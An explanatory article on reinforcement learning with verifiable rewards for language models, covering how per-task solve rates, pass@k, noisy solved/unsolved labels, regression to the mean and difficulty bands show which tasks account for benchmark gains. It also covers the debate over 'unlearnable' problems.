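# Tracking which tasks become solved during reinforcement learning, and what it says about benchmark gains

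## How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works and what a benchmark score averages

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. The model attempts a task, an automatic check determines whether the attempt succeeded, and training updates the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Developers use RLVR on mathematics problems with known answers, programming tasks that come with tests, and increasingly office work inside simulated software. They usually judge the result with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that the model attempts before and after training.

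A benchmark score is an average over all the benchmark's tasks, so it doesn't show which tasks the model has started to solve or how closely they resemble the ones it practised on. One way to find out is to record how often the model solves each task at several points during training, then compare the tasks whose solve rates changed with the training material. This practice has no agreed name or standard protocol, and its parts come from separate work on training efficiency, evaluation and data.

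### One training step

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training language models after pretraining. Earlier reinforcement learning for these models mostly relied on a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for any other.

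Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe a task as a prompt and a grader. The environment is the set of actions open to the model and the setting in which they take effect. For a bug-fixing task, the environment supplies a code repository in a fixed state and the tools to edit it, and the grader runs the tests. Most mathematics problems need no environment, and the grader only compares the model's answer with a reference answer. The grader is also called a verifier, and one complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

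Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. A single step begins when the training program draws a batch of tasks. For each task the current model produces a group of G attempts, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the attempts differ. The verifier then gives attempt i a reward r_i, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. From these rewards the algorithm computes an advantage for each attempt:

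A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

The update makes the text of an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Every word in an attempt shares the same advantage, so the update also reinforces a muddled argument that ends in a correct answer.

Training reinforces a success more strongly when fewer of the G attempts succeed. Suppose G is 8 and two attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to about +2.65 and the seven failures get about −0.38 each.

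Batch sizes vary widely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 48 tasks per step with 16 attempts each. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a 12-billion-parameter model for programming work, reports 256 tasks with 16 attempts each. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts per step. The formula varies too. The Mellum 2 developers do not divide by the standard deviation, and they compare each attempt with the average of the others in its group. Some recipes also keep a KL penalty, which holds the model close to an earlier version of itself, but Khatri and colleagues and the Mellum 2 team leave it out. All these versions score each attempt against others at the same task.

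### Groups that give no signal

That comparison fails when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the group mean, so the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which leaves the formula undefined, and standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. The same happens when all eight succeed. Without the division, the advantage is still zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about groups with no successes under several other algorithms, so the problem is not specific to GRPO.

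A KL penalty, if the recipe has one, still acts on such a group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a test of the penalty's effect by itself. The researchers trained a small model on 190 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, each of which it had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished, so the penalty dominated the update and training mainly held the model near its starting point.

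How often a task produces such a group depends on its solve rate p, the probability that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all G succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so:

Probability of no signal = p^G + (1 − p)^G

Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) derive this expression in *Goldilocks RL* and point out that it is smallest at p = 1/2 and approaches 1 as p nears 0 or 1. With G = 8 attempts, it is below 1% at p = 1/2. If the model solves a task only once in fifty tries (p = 0.02), the first term is negligible and the second is 0.98^8, or about 0.85, so about 85% of visits to that task yield nothing. Raising G to 32 quadruples the computation, but 0.98^32 is about 0.52, so more than half of the visits still yield nothing. At p = 0, every visit yields nothing, whatever the group size.

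Real task sets contain many such cases. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, ran a 1.7-billion-parameter model eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems before any training. It failed every time on 34.3% of them and succeeded every time on 17.1%. During training on randomly drawn problems, 62% of groups gave no signal with four attempts per problem, 48% with eight, 37% with sixteen and 31% with thirty-two. The decline is slow because most of the groups without signal come from problems with solve rates very near 0 or 1, where extra attempts help least. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model on another mathematics set, and fewer than half of the problems produced even one correct answer in 32 attempts. Many developers now discard groups without signal, as the MiMo team does, or select tasks by difficulty beforehand.

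The direct training signal therefore comes from tasks that the model solves some of the time. The success rate on a task with no successes can still change, because all tasks share one set of parameters and an update from one task can change behaviour on another. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the queries went from uniform to mixed results during training. Some of those changes probably reflect sampling luck, since a task with p = 0.02 will occasionally give a mixed group without any learning.

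### Solve rate, pass@k and the benchmark score

A solve rate is specific to one task and one checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. Researchers can't observe this rate directly, so they run n attempts, count c successes and use c/n as an estimate, which has sampling error. Test conditions also affect the estimate. Qu and colleagues warn that a tight limit on answer length cuts off some attempts before they finish and makes easy problems look hard.

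Evaluators often want to know whether the model can solve a task at all if it gets several tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For one task with solve rate p and independent attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a benchmark, pass@k is the average of this quantity over the tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made the measure familiar with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. They display three of these problems, on which their model Codex had solve rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives the other columns:

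| Solve rate (pass@1) | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Mean: 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The mean of 0.36 doesn't match the success rate of any of the three problems. With more attempts, the middle problem is almost certain to be solved, but the hardest has less than an even chance of being solved even in a hundred attempts. Over all of HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

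It is tempting to estimate pass@k by putting c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen and colleagues show that this is biased; because the formula curves, the answer comes out too low on average. They generate 200 attempts per problem and use a different expression:

Estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the n recorded. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success, so the whole expression is the chance that k attempts chosen at random include at least one success.

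The ordinary benchmark score is the case k = 1. For N tasks with equal weight and solve rates p_1 to p_N, the expected score is the mean solve rate:

Score = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N

A single attempt at each task gives a rough estimate of this mean, and repeated attempts give a steadier one. Labels such as avg@16 or average@3 show the number of attempts per task. Some developers instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. Each task then counts as solved or unsolved, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

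*Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) describes two training runs that illustrate how little a mean solve rate reveals. Both used groups of eight. In one, the model began by solving about 30% of its attempts at GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and gained 12 points on that benchmark. In the other, the model began at about 77% on MATH and gained nothing. The paper attributes the failure to groups that were uniform or nearly so. But if every problem had a solve rate of exactly 0.77, only about 12% of groups would be uniform, according to the formula above. The explanation works best if many of the problems had solve rates close to 0 or 1, and a mean of 77% can't confirm that or rule it out. The two runs also started from different checkpoints and trained on different problems, so the solve rate may only partly explain the different results.

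### Training set, held-out split and external benchmark

The meaning of a score depends on where its tasks came from. During training, the model is rewarded on the tasks in the training set and may be given the same ones many times. A rising solve rate on those tasks can therefore come from better mathematical ability or from familiarity with the particular problems.

To separate the two, researchers set some tasks aside before training begins, called a held-out split. Khatri and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 problems from a mathematics collection of about 53,000 and trained on the rest. Every 100 steps, they ran the model 16 times on each of the 1,000. The held-out problems come from the same source as the training problems and have much the same style and spread of difficulty. Success on them is therefore evidence of learning beyond individual problems, but only within one kind of material.

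An external benchmark is a collection of tasks assembled separately from the training set. Khatri and colleagues used the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and interpreted improvement on it as generalisation beyond the training distribution. It is hard to say how far beyond, since both collections consist of mathematics problems with checkable answers. External benchmarks can also closely resemble the training set. The *DeepSeekMath* team trained on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, so they classed those two benchmarks as in-domain and all their others as out-of-domain.

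Koyluoglu's experiment has all three kinds of set. Koyluoglu started with 40,308 problems, removed 1,531 duplicates and seven problems that also appear in MATH500, an external benchmark, and then held out 300 problems for validation and 500 for testing. The experiment compared a new way of choosing training problems with random choice. In two configurations, the new method led by about two points on the held-out test problems and about one point on MATH500. The smaller lead on MATH500 may be partly an artefact, because Koyluoglu picked the two configurations with the largest held-out lead. Even so, the gap between two models can depend on whether the test problems come from the training source or from elsewhere.

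The Mellum 2 report gives a typical before-and-after comparison. Reinforcement learning on tasks that included mathematics and programming raised the AIME score of the version that answers without extended reasoning from 29.9% to 41.7%. The score averages two exams of 30 questions each under greedy decoding, so the model went from about 18 correct answers to about 25. The same rise would result if the model gained seven questions and lost none, or gained twelve and lost five. The two percentages don't show which questions changed or whether those questions resembled the training problems.

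## What counts as a task moving from unsolved to solved

To find out which AIME questions Mellum 2 gained and lost, an evaluator needs the result for every question at both checkpoints and a rule for when a question counts as solved. The choice of rule matters because even an unchanged model can appear to gain and lose tasks.

### Four outcomes between two checkpoints

A task can be solved or unsolved at each of two checkpoints, which gives four outcomes:

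| | Solved later | Unsolved later |
|---|---|---|
| Solved earlier | stays solved | lost |
| Unsolved earlier | newly solved | stays unsolved |

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls a task that stays solved "preservation", a lost task "shrinkage", a newly solved task "expansion" and a task that stays unsolved "out of support". Its retention rate is the share of earlier successes that stay solved, and its discovery rate is the share of later successes that are newly solved.

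When a benchmark marks each task as solved or unsolved, gains and losses can cancel completely in the total. Wu and colleagues compared AceReason-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, with its starting model on 50 language questions, giving each model at least a thousand attempts per question. Each model solved 12 questions, or 24%, but only ten were the same, so the trained model had gained two and lost two.

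*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes a small example. With 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20, and the trained model solved 19 of those same 20. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed. The developers cancelled a longer run because of this result, though they warn that 30 problems don't give a tight confidence interval. The one lost problem may well be due to chance in sampling.

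When the score is a mean solve rate, a task can raise the score without moving from unsolved to solved. A task whose solve rate rises from 0.3 to 0.9 counts as solved both before and after under almost any rule, so counts of newly solved tasks describe only part of a gain.

A task can switch between solved and unsolved from one checkpoint to another. Wu and colleagues followed one run on 675 olympiad problems, with 256 attempts per problem. Compared with the start, the model had 13 newly solved problems at step 30 but only 5 at step 300, while the number of problems it no longer solved rose from 22 to 61.

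*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes two measures for such histories. The Ever Correct Score is the share of tasks the model answers correctly at one or more checkpoints. The Temporal Forgetting Score is the share it answers correctly at some checkpoint but wrongly at the last one. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the forgetting score ranges from 6.4% to 56.1%.

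Random variation has many chances to affect both measures. Suppose a model's answer to a question varies more or less at random between checkpoints and is correct one time in five. Over eight checkpoints, the probability that it is correct at least once among the first seven and wrong at the eighth is (1 − 0.8^7) × 0.8, or about 0.63. The question would count as forgotten more often than not, although the model never solved it reliably.

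*Agentic-OPD* (2026) deals with this by also counting the tasks that at least two or at least three checkpoints solve. In the example above, requiring three earlier successes cuts the probability of false forgetting from 63% to 12%. The experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model in five domains where it had to interact with outside systems over several turns. At step 500, the last checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, while at least three checkpoints had solved 4,553. The last checkpoint therefore failed at least 1,745 tasks that three or more earlier checkpoints had solved.

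### Three meanings of "unsolved"

All these counts depend on what "unsolved" means. It can mean that the model's solve rate on a task is zero, that the rate is below some threshold, or that the model failed all N attempts.

A task's success rate is rarely exactly zero. A language model gives every possible next word some probability, however small. Wu and colleagues point out that every finite answer the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability. The rate can be zero if the sampling settings remove unlikely words or a length limit cuts off every correct answer. No number of failed attempts can prove that the rate is zero.

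A threshold on the solve rate is easier to defend. The evaluator picks a small number such as 0.1 and calls a task unsolved, or hard, if its solve rate is lower. This gives a definite set of tasks, but the evaluator has to estimate each rate from a limited number of attempts. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.1 and 32 attempts, so a task falls below the threshold if the model solves it three times or fewer. That happens 93% of the time for a task with a true solve rate of 0.05, and 27% of the time for one with a true rate of 0.15. A task with a true rate of exactly 0.1 falls below the threshold in 60% of evaluations, so two evaluations of the same model disagree about it almost half the time.

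With only eight attempts per task, a measured solve rate "below 0.1" means no successes at all, because one success already gives 0.125. A task with a true solve rate of 0.2 fails all eight attempts 17% of the time.

"No success in N attempts" has the advantage that anyone can observe it directly. Its meaning depends on N, and a confidence limit makes the dependence exact. If a model fails n independent attempts, the highest solve rate still compatible with the result at confidence level 1 − α is the rate u at which n failures in a row would have probability α:

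(1 − u)^n = α, so u = 1 − α^(1/n)

If a model fails all eight attempts at a task, its solve rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. This limit falls to 8.9% after 32 failures, 2.3% after 128 and 0.037% after 8,192, the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues used for mathematics. After n failures and no successes, the limit is roughly 3/n.

Verifiers for mathematics usually check only the final answer, so they can accept a lucky guess. Wu and colleagues warn that even rare false acceptances can change the count of solved tasks when the model has thousands of tries. A model that guesses correctly once in a thousand attempts on average will almost certainly "solve" the task within 8,192 attempts.

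A model can also fail because of the test conditions. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, at fixed limits on answer length. It counts a problem as unsolved only if the model finishes all eight attempts and gets them all wrong. This excludes problems the model may have missed only because the limit cut off its answers.

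### False movement

Suppose a task has a solve rate of 0.02 at both checkpoints, so training has made no difference to it, and it counts as unsolved if all 32 attempts fail. At the earlier checkpoint, all 32 fail with probability 0.98^32, or about 0.52. At the later checkpoint, at least one of 32 new attempts succeeds with probability of about 0.48. The task therefore looks newly solved with probability 0.52 × 0.48, or about a quarter.

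It is as likely to appear lost as newly solved. Among 1,000 such tasks, about 250 would appear newly solved, 250 lost, 275 unsolved throughout and 225 solved throughout. The benchmark score would hardly change, and the 250 "newly solved" tasks would appear so only by chance.

For any solve rate p that stays the same:

Probability of a false gain = f × (1 − f), where f = (1 − p)^N

The product is largest, at one quarter, when the model is as likely as not to fail all N attempts. That happens when p is about 0.7/N. More attempts therefore move the problem to tasks with rarer successes:

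| Unchanged solve rate | False gain, 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 13% | 25% | 7% |
| 0.005 | 4% | 13% | 25% |

Whether a larger N reduces the total number of false gains depends on how many tasks have solve rates in the vulnerable range. A benchmark with many very hard tasks may have as many false gains at 128 attempts as at 32.

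One check is to compare gains with losses. If no solve rate has changed, a task that switches is equally likely to switch in either direction, so the two counts should be about equal. Yang found this pattern on 300 physics problems with 18 pairs of models. In 128 cases the trained model solved a problem that its starting model had finished eight times and got wrong each time, and in 153 cases the reverse happened. A fair coin tossed 281 times often gives a split that uneven. The cases aren't fully independent, since several trained models share a starting model, but the counts show no sign that gains outnumber losses.

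Wu and colleagues found a different pattern in ProRL-1.5B-v2, which its developers trained for an unusually long time. Out of 3,404 questions, it gained 48 and lost 175 relative to its starting model. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would almost never occur, so sampling luck can't explain the excess of losses, though it could still account for many of the 48 gains.

Yang corrects for lucky successes by taking the trained model's score on problems that the starting model leaves unsolved and subtracting the starting model's score on problems that the trained model leaves unsolved. Lucky successes should contribute about equally to both scores and cancel. But real gains and real losses also cancel, so the result measures only the net change.

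An evaluator needs more attempts per problem to learn which individual gains are real. Yang took 121 physics problems that only the trained models had solved in eight attempts and gave the starting models 56 more tries at each. The starting models solved 87, so for those problems "unsolved" had meant only "not solved in eight attempts". Training may still have raised the solve rate on some of them. A rise from 0.03 to 0.6, for example, is a large gain even though the starting model could sometimes solve the task. The remaining 34 problems may or may not show a new ability.

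A stricter rule for success also helps. Yang includes a version of the measure that counts a formerly unsolved problem only if the other model solves it in at least half of its attempts. If the solve rate stays at 0.02, the probability of four or more successes in eight attempts is about one in 100,000. However, the rule misses real but modest gains, such as a rise from 0.02 to 0.2.

One compromise is to run a significance test on the success counts before and after training. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, an increase from 0 successes in 32 attempts to 5 in 32 falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level, and an increase to 6 in 32 is significant. An increase from 0 to 1 is far from significant. In a benchmark with thousands of tasks, some tasks whose underlying success rate hasn't changed can still pass the test by chance.

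### Regression to the mean and fresh baselines

A related error arises when an evaluator selects the tasks that the model failed and then measures how much the model improved on them. These include tasks with low solve rates, but also tasks on which the model was merely unlucky. When the evaluator tests the model again, the bad luck doesn't repeat and the average goes up, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

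Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks that a model solves 5% of the time and 500 that it solves 30% of the time. The evaluator runs eight attempts at each task and keeps those with no success, which will be about 332 of the harder tasks and 29 of the easier ones. The measured solve rate on these tasks is 0%, but their true average is about 7%. Even if training does nothing, the next evaluation of these tasks will show an improvement from 0% to about 7%.

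To fix this, the evaluator can select the tasks using one batch of attempts, then run a second batch at the same earlier checkpoint and use it as the baseline for the later checkpoint. In the example, this fresh baseline would be about 7%, and the false gain would disappear. If new attempts would take too much compute, the evaluator can split the existing ones. Yang did this when examining problems on which the trained models did better, using four of the eight attempts to pick the problems and the other four to score them.

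The same bias can also make a model appear to forget tasks. If an evaluator selects tasks that the model solved at the earlier checkpoint, some of those successes were lucky and may not recur at the later one. With 32 attempts per task and a solve rate of 0.02 per attempt at both checkpoints, only 48% of the selected tasks would count as solved again. A low retention rate is therefore hard to interpret without evaluating the earlier checkpoint a second time to measure how many successes would have disappeared even without further training.

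### Tasks that earn reward but hardly improve

In 2026 two groups of researchers disagreed over a set of tasks for which all these choices matter. Chen, He and Zhao asked whether a model always learns a hard task once it has produced some correct attempts at it. They used GRPO to train three small models on mathematics problems and studied the problems with an initial solve rate below 0.1. They called a problem unlearnable if it earned reward during training but still had a measured solve rate below 0.1 at the end. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and kept only the problems that received the same label in every run. They also excluded any problem that earned no reward in one or more runs.

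| Share of hard problems | Unlearnable | Learnable | No reward in at least one run | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

The last column, calculated by subtraction, covers problems that earned reward in all three runs but counted as learnable in some and unlearnable in others. For Qwen2.5-3B, this group is larger than either labelled group, which suggests that the labels are unstable.

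Chen, He and Zhao then tested several explanations for the lack of progress. To test the obvious one, that these problems produce too few correct attempts, the researchers generated four times as many attempts as usual and gave every problem exactly one correct and seven incorrect attempts per update, reusing earlier successes where necessary. Learnable problems improved more slowly, but the gap between them and the unlearnable problems remained. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with 64 attempts per group, barely raised the average reward. Training directly on a larger model's correct solutions didn't close the gap either.

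They also examined two safeguards that keep updates small, the KL penalty and clipping. Clipping limits how far a single update can change the probability of a word. Both safeguards could in principle suppress learning from unusual solutions, but relaxing either one made no difference. Correct solutions to unlearnable problems were also no less probable under the model than those to other problems, and clipping affected all groups about equally.

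The researchers favour an explanation based on gradients. A problem's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. The researchers sampled 100 problems from each group, made 1,000 attempts at each, and averaged the gradients of the correct attempts. They then measured the cosine similarity between these averages, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The unlearnable problems' gradients were much less similar to those of the rest of the training set, so training on other problems would help little in solving them.

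The correct attempts at these problems also tended to contain poor reasoning, according to ratings by another language model. In one case the model confused a solid region with a square, made several further errors, and still arrived at the right volume. Practice on similar problems or on subproblems didn't help much with the originals. Chen, He and Zhao conclude that the model represents these problems badly and that this is hard to fix with reinforcement learning. They found higher gradient similarity in models that had extensive additional training before reinforcement learning.

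They describe their definition of "unlearnable" as a practical tool and expect some problems to lie near the boundary. They note that some unlearnable problems improve sharply if training continues long enough, though performance on other problems then drops. The definition selects problems by their poor final result, so the group's flat average partly follows from the definition.

### How stable the labels are

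In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 1,023 problems from MATH, groups of eight attempts and five training runs with different random seeds. They kept the published division into 586 easy, 159 learnable and 156 unlearnable problems, and fitted a straight line to each problem's reward over 120 training steps.

In the main run, the solve rate on problems labeled unlearnable rose by 4.2 percentage points per 100 steps (95% interval 2.6 to 5.9), compared with 11.2 points for learnable problems and 38.0 for easy ones. The unlearnable group improved in all five runs, at roughly a third of the learnable rate, so as a group these problems are slow to learn rather than unlearnable.

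A separate evaluation supports this. Chakma and colleagues made 256 attempts at each of the 156 problems before and after training, and the solve rate rose by 12 to 13 percentage points in every run. The other team had selected the problems, so the attempts before training were a fresh baseline, and regression from unlucky initial attempts can't explain the rise. The average solve rate must also have ended above the 0.1 threshold that defined the group. The increase is larger than the straight-line slope suggests, perhaps because much of the progress came early or because the sampling conditions differed.

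Some improvement was likely in a new set of runs, because the original selection favoured problems whose scores happened to be low at the end of the old runs. Chakma and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) during training, compared with 5,120 in the original, and used smaller batches. Their result is strong evidence that scores on this group of problems can improve, but their experiment was not an exact rerun.

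They had more trouble establishing which problems belong in the group. They made 128 attempts at each of the 1,023 problems with one fixed checkpoint and found 292 with a measured solve rate of 0.1 or less. From these they dropped the problems that earned no reward, as the original definition requires. The number left depended heavily on how they combined the five runs:

| Problems dropped from the 292 | Problems left |
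|---|---|
| No reward in at least one of five runs | 74 |
| No reward in one particular run | 145 to 150 |
| No success in the 128-attempt evaluation | 181 |
| No reward in any of the five runs | 228 |

The rule that leaves 74 problems is the published one, applied to five runs instead of three. Extra runs make this rule stricter, although a researcher might expect them to make it more accurate. Each problem came up about 6.7 times per run, for about 53 attempts. If a problem's solve rate stayed at 0.02, it would have a 34% chance of earning no reward in a given run and only a 12% chance of earning reward in all five. The published rule would therefore usually drop it, while the most lenient rule would drop it less than 1% of the time.

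The rule also treats missing reward as if it showed that the model couldn't solve the problem. It removed 218 of the 292 problems, but the model solved 116 of those 218 at least once in the 128-attempt evaluation. The 181 problems in the table are these 116 plus 65 of the 74 that the published rule keeps. One passage of the paper describes the 181 as problems with no success, but that contradicts the paper's counts.

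To find out how much of the disagreement came from training, Chakma and colleagues evaluated one checkpoint twice. They measured agreement as the number of problems labeled hard in both evaluations, divided by the number labeled hard in at least one. With 32 attempts per problem, agreement was 0.80 between the two evaluations of the same checkpoint and 0.75 between models from different training runs. So most of the apparent difference between runs would have appeared without any difference in training.

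They then worked out how many attempts a stable label requires. Let q(p) be the probability that a problem with solve rate p gets the label in one evaluation. Two independent evaluations both give it the label with probability q², and at least one does so with probability 2q − q². Averaged over all problems, this gives:

Expected agreement = average of q² / average of (2q − q²)

The calculation depends on the spread of true solve rates, which the researchers estimated from the 128-attempt evaluation after allowing for its sampling error. The predicted agreement is 0.63 with 8 attempts and 0.73 with 16. An agreement of 0.63 means that about 77% of the problems in one hard set also appear in the next. Agreement reaches 0.80 with about 40 attempts, and is projected to reach 0.90 with 242 and 0.95 with 2,111.

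Chakma and colleagues tested the method by recording two predictions before collecting the data. They predicted an agreement of 0.81 for 40 attempts and 0.84 for 64 attempts, and measured 0.85 and 0.87, both within the predicted intervals. The figures of 242 and 2,111 lie beyond the range of the data, and they advise against relying on them without further measurement. All the figures apply only to this model, this set of problems and the threshold of 0.1. If few problems had solve rates near the threshold, far fewer attempts would be enough.

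It is also better to pool the attempts and apply the threshold once than to split them into blocks. A single estimate from 128 attempts gave an agreement of 0.88. Dividing the same number into four blocks of 32, and counting a problem as hard only if it met the threshold in all four, gave 0.79.

Unstable labels did less damage to training than to claims about individual problems. Chakma and colleagues dropped either a small or a large version of the hard set from the training data, which removed about 5% or 28% of the useful training signal. Accuracy on 500 held-out problems was 31.2% after dropping the small version and 31.0% after dropping the large one. The experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about half a point.

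### What remains of the gradient evidence

The gradient comparison also has a sampling problem. A gradient averaged over only a few correct attempts is noisy, and noise in unrelated directions pulls the cosine similarity towards zero. Hard problems yield fewer correct attempts, so their gradients would look less similar even if the underlying directions were equally aligned. With 200 attempts per problem, Chakma and colleagues obtained a median of 8 correct attempts for unlearnable problems and 65 for easy ones.

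They therefore compared the groups again with equal numbers of correct attempts:

| Correct attempts averaged per problem | Similarity among unlearnable problems | Similarity among easy problems | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.062 | 1.58 |
| 11 | 0.090 | 0.139 | 1.54 |
| All available | 0.141 | 0.329 | 2.33 |

The similarity among easy problems rises fivefold between the first row and the last, although the problems and the model are the same. Using equal numbers reduces the ratio between the groups from 2.33 to 1.54, closing about half the gap on a logarithmic scale. The 95% interval for the lower ratio is 1.26 to 1.88, so a real difference probably remains.

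The size of the correction is uncertain. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems in this analysis had the 11 correct attempts needed for the comparison, and those are the easier ones. Eleven of them had initial solve rates above 0.1, so they weren't hard by that measure. Chen, He and Zhao made 1,000 attempts per problem, five times as many as this analysis, which should have left less noise in their gradients. The correction to their original figures might therefore be smaller.

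Chakma and colleagues also checked whether slow problems contribute to fewer updates, since a group of attempts that all get the same result gives no signal. Unlearnable problems contributed to an average of 2.1 updates per run, against 3.1 for learnable ones. But 35 of the 156 unlearnable problems contributed at least as often as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not hold them back either, because it gives rare successes more weight.

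One remaining possible explanation is the quality of the successful attempts. A success based on bad reasoning earns the same reward as any other, but the model may not be able to repeat it. The low ratings that Chen, He and Zhao report fit this explanation. Chakma and colleagues couldn't test it because they hadn't saved the text of the training attempts.

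## Which tasks account for a benchmark gain

Labels for individual tasks are noisy, but the average solve rate of a group of tasks is much steadier, so an evaluator can use it to find out where a benchmark gain came from. The evaluator sorts the tasks by their solve rates from before training, divides them into groups called difficulty bands, and calculates how much each band adds to the score.

### Splitting the gain

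If band b holds a share w_b of the tasks and training moves its mean solve rate from p_b to p_b′, then:

Change in score = sum over all bands of w_b × (p_b′ − p_b)

This is exact as long as every task stays in the band where it started. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and two training runs both raise the score from 27% to 45.6%:

| Initial band | Tasks | Before | After run A | Points added | After run B | Points added |
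|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 12.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Medium | 30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 6.0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Hard | 30 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 18.6 |
| All | 100 | 0.27 | 0.456 | 18.6 | 0.456 | 18.6 |

In run A, the model mainly became more reliable at tasks it could already solve some of the time. In run B, the whole gain came from tasks the model had never solved before. A user with a hard task would need about fifty tries per success with the model from run A and fewer than two with the model from run B.

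A count of newly solved tasks can obscure this difference. With 32 attempts per task, about 14 of the 30 hard tasks in run A would have at least one success, although the hard tasks account for only 3% of the gain. The band's mean success rate is more informative. It averages 960 attempts and has a standard error of about half a percentage point, even though any single task has a roughly even chance of being labeled solved.

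Different patterns of success across tasks can give the same band mean. Run B's mean of 0.62 in the hard band could mean that the model solves every hard task 62% of the time, or that it always solves about 19 of them and never solves the other 11. The bands also differ in how much they can improve. The easy tasks could add at most 16 points and the hard ones 30. Run A gained three quarters of the possible points in the easy band and 2% in the hard band.

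The evaluator should use one batch of attempts to form the bands and another to measure the starting rates, because of the regression to the mean described earlier. The error can be large when problems are selected by their results. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes eight problems that a base model and its trained version both failed in all 16 attempts, but that a third variant solved at least once. The third variant's accuracy on them was 9.4% at first, but 3.6% when measured with 256 attempts per problem.

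### Most of the gain comes from partly solved tasks

Most published training runs look more like run A. *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) breaks down the gain from a run that trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems. The run was part of the 3.1 update to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, an open model family that outsiders can trace back to its training data.

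The benchmark was the 2025 AIME, which has 30 questions. Noukhovitch labeled a question hard if the model failed all 32 attempts before training, and divided the rest evenly into medium and easy. The average solve rates before training were 0% for hard questions, 3.8% for medium and 22.7% for easy. Most of the rise in the overall score during training came from the easiest questions. At the end, the model still failed all 32 attempts on most of the hard ones. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, a name that usually refers to the biblical line that those who already have will be given more.

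Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the result, since it exaggerates improvement on hard questions. The exam's small size is a bigger concern, since two or three questions can change a band's average a lot.

In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a larger set. They trained models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH using GRPO, then sampled 64 attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH500. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved mostly on problems with middling initial solve rates. Its largest gain was about 45 percentage points on training problems, for those that started near 40%, and about 35 points on test problems, for those that started near 60%.

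A model that is right 60% of the time can usually get the answer by making several attempts and taking the most common result, so some of the test gain was available without training. Of the hard problems the model could not solve before training, it learned to solve two in the training sample and none in the test set.

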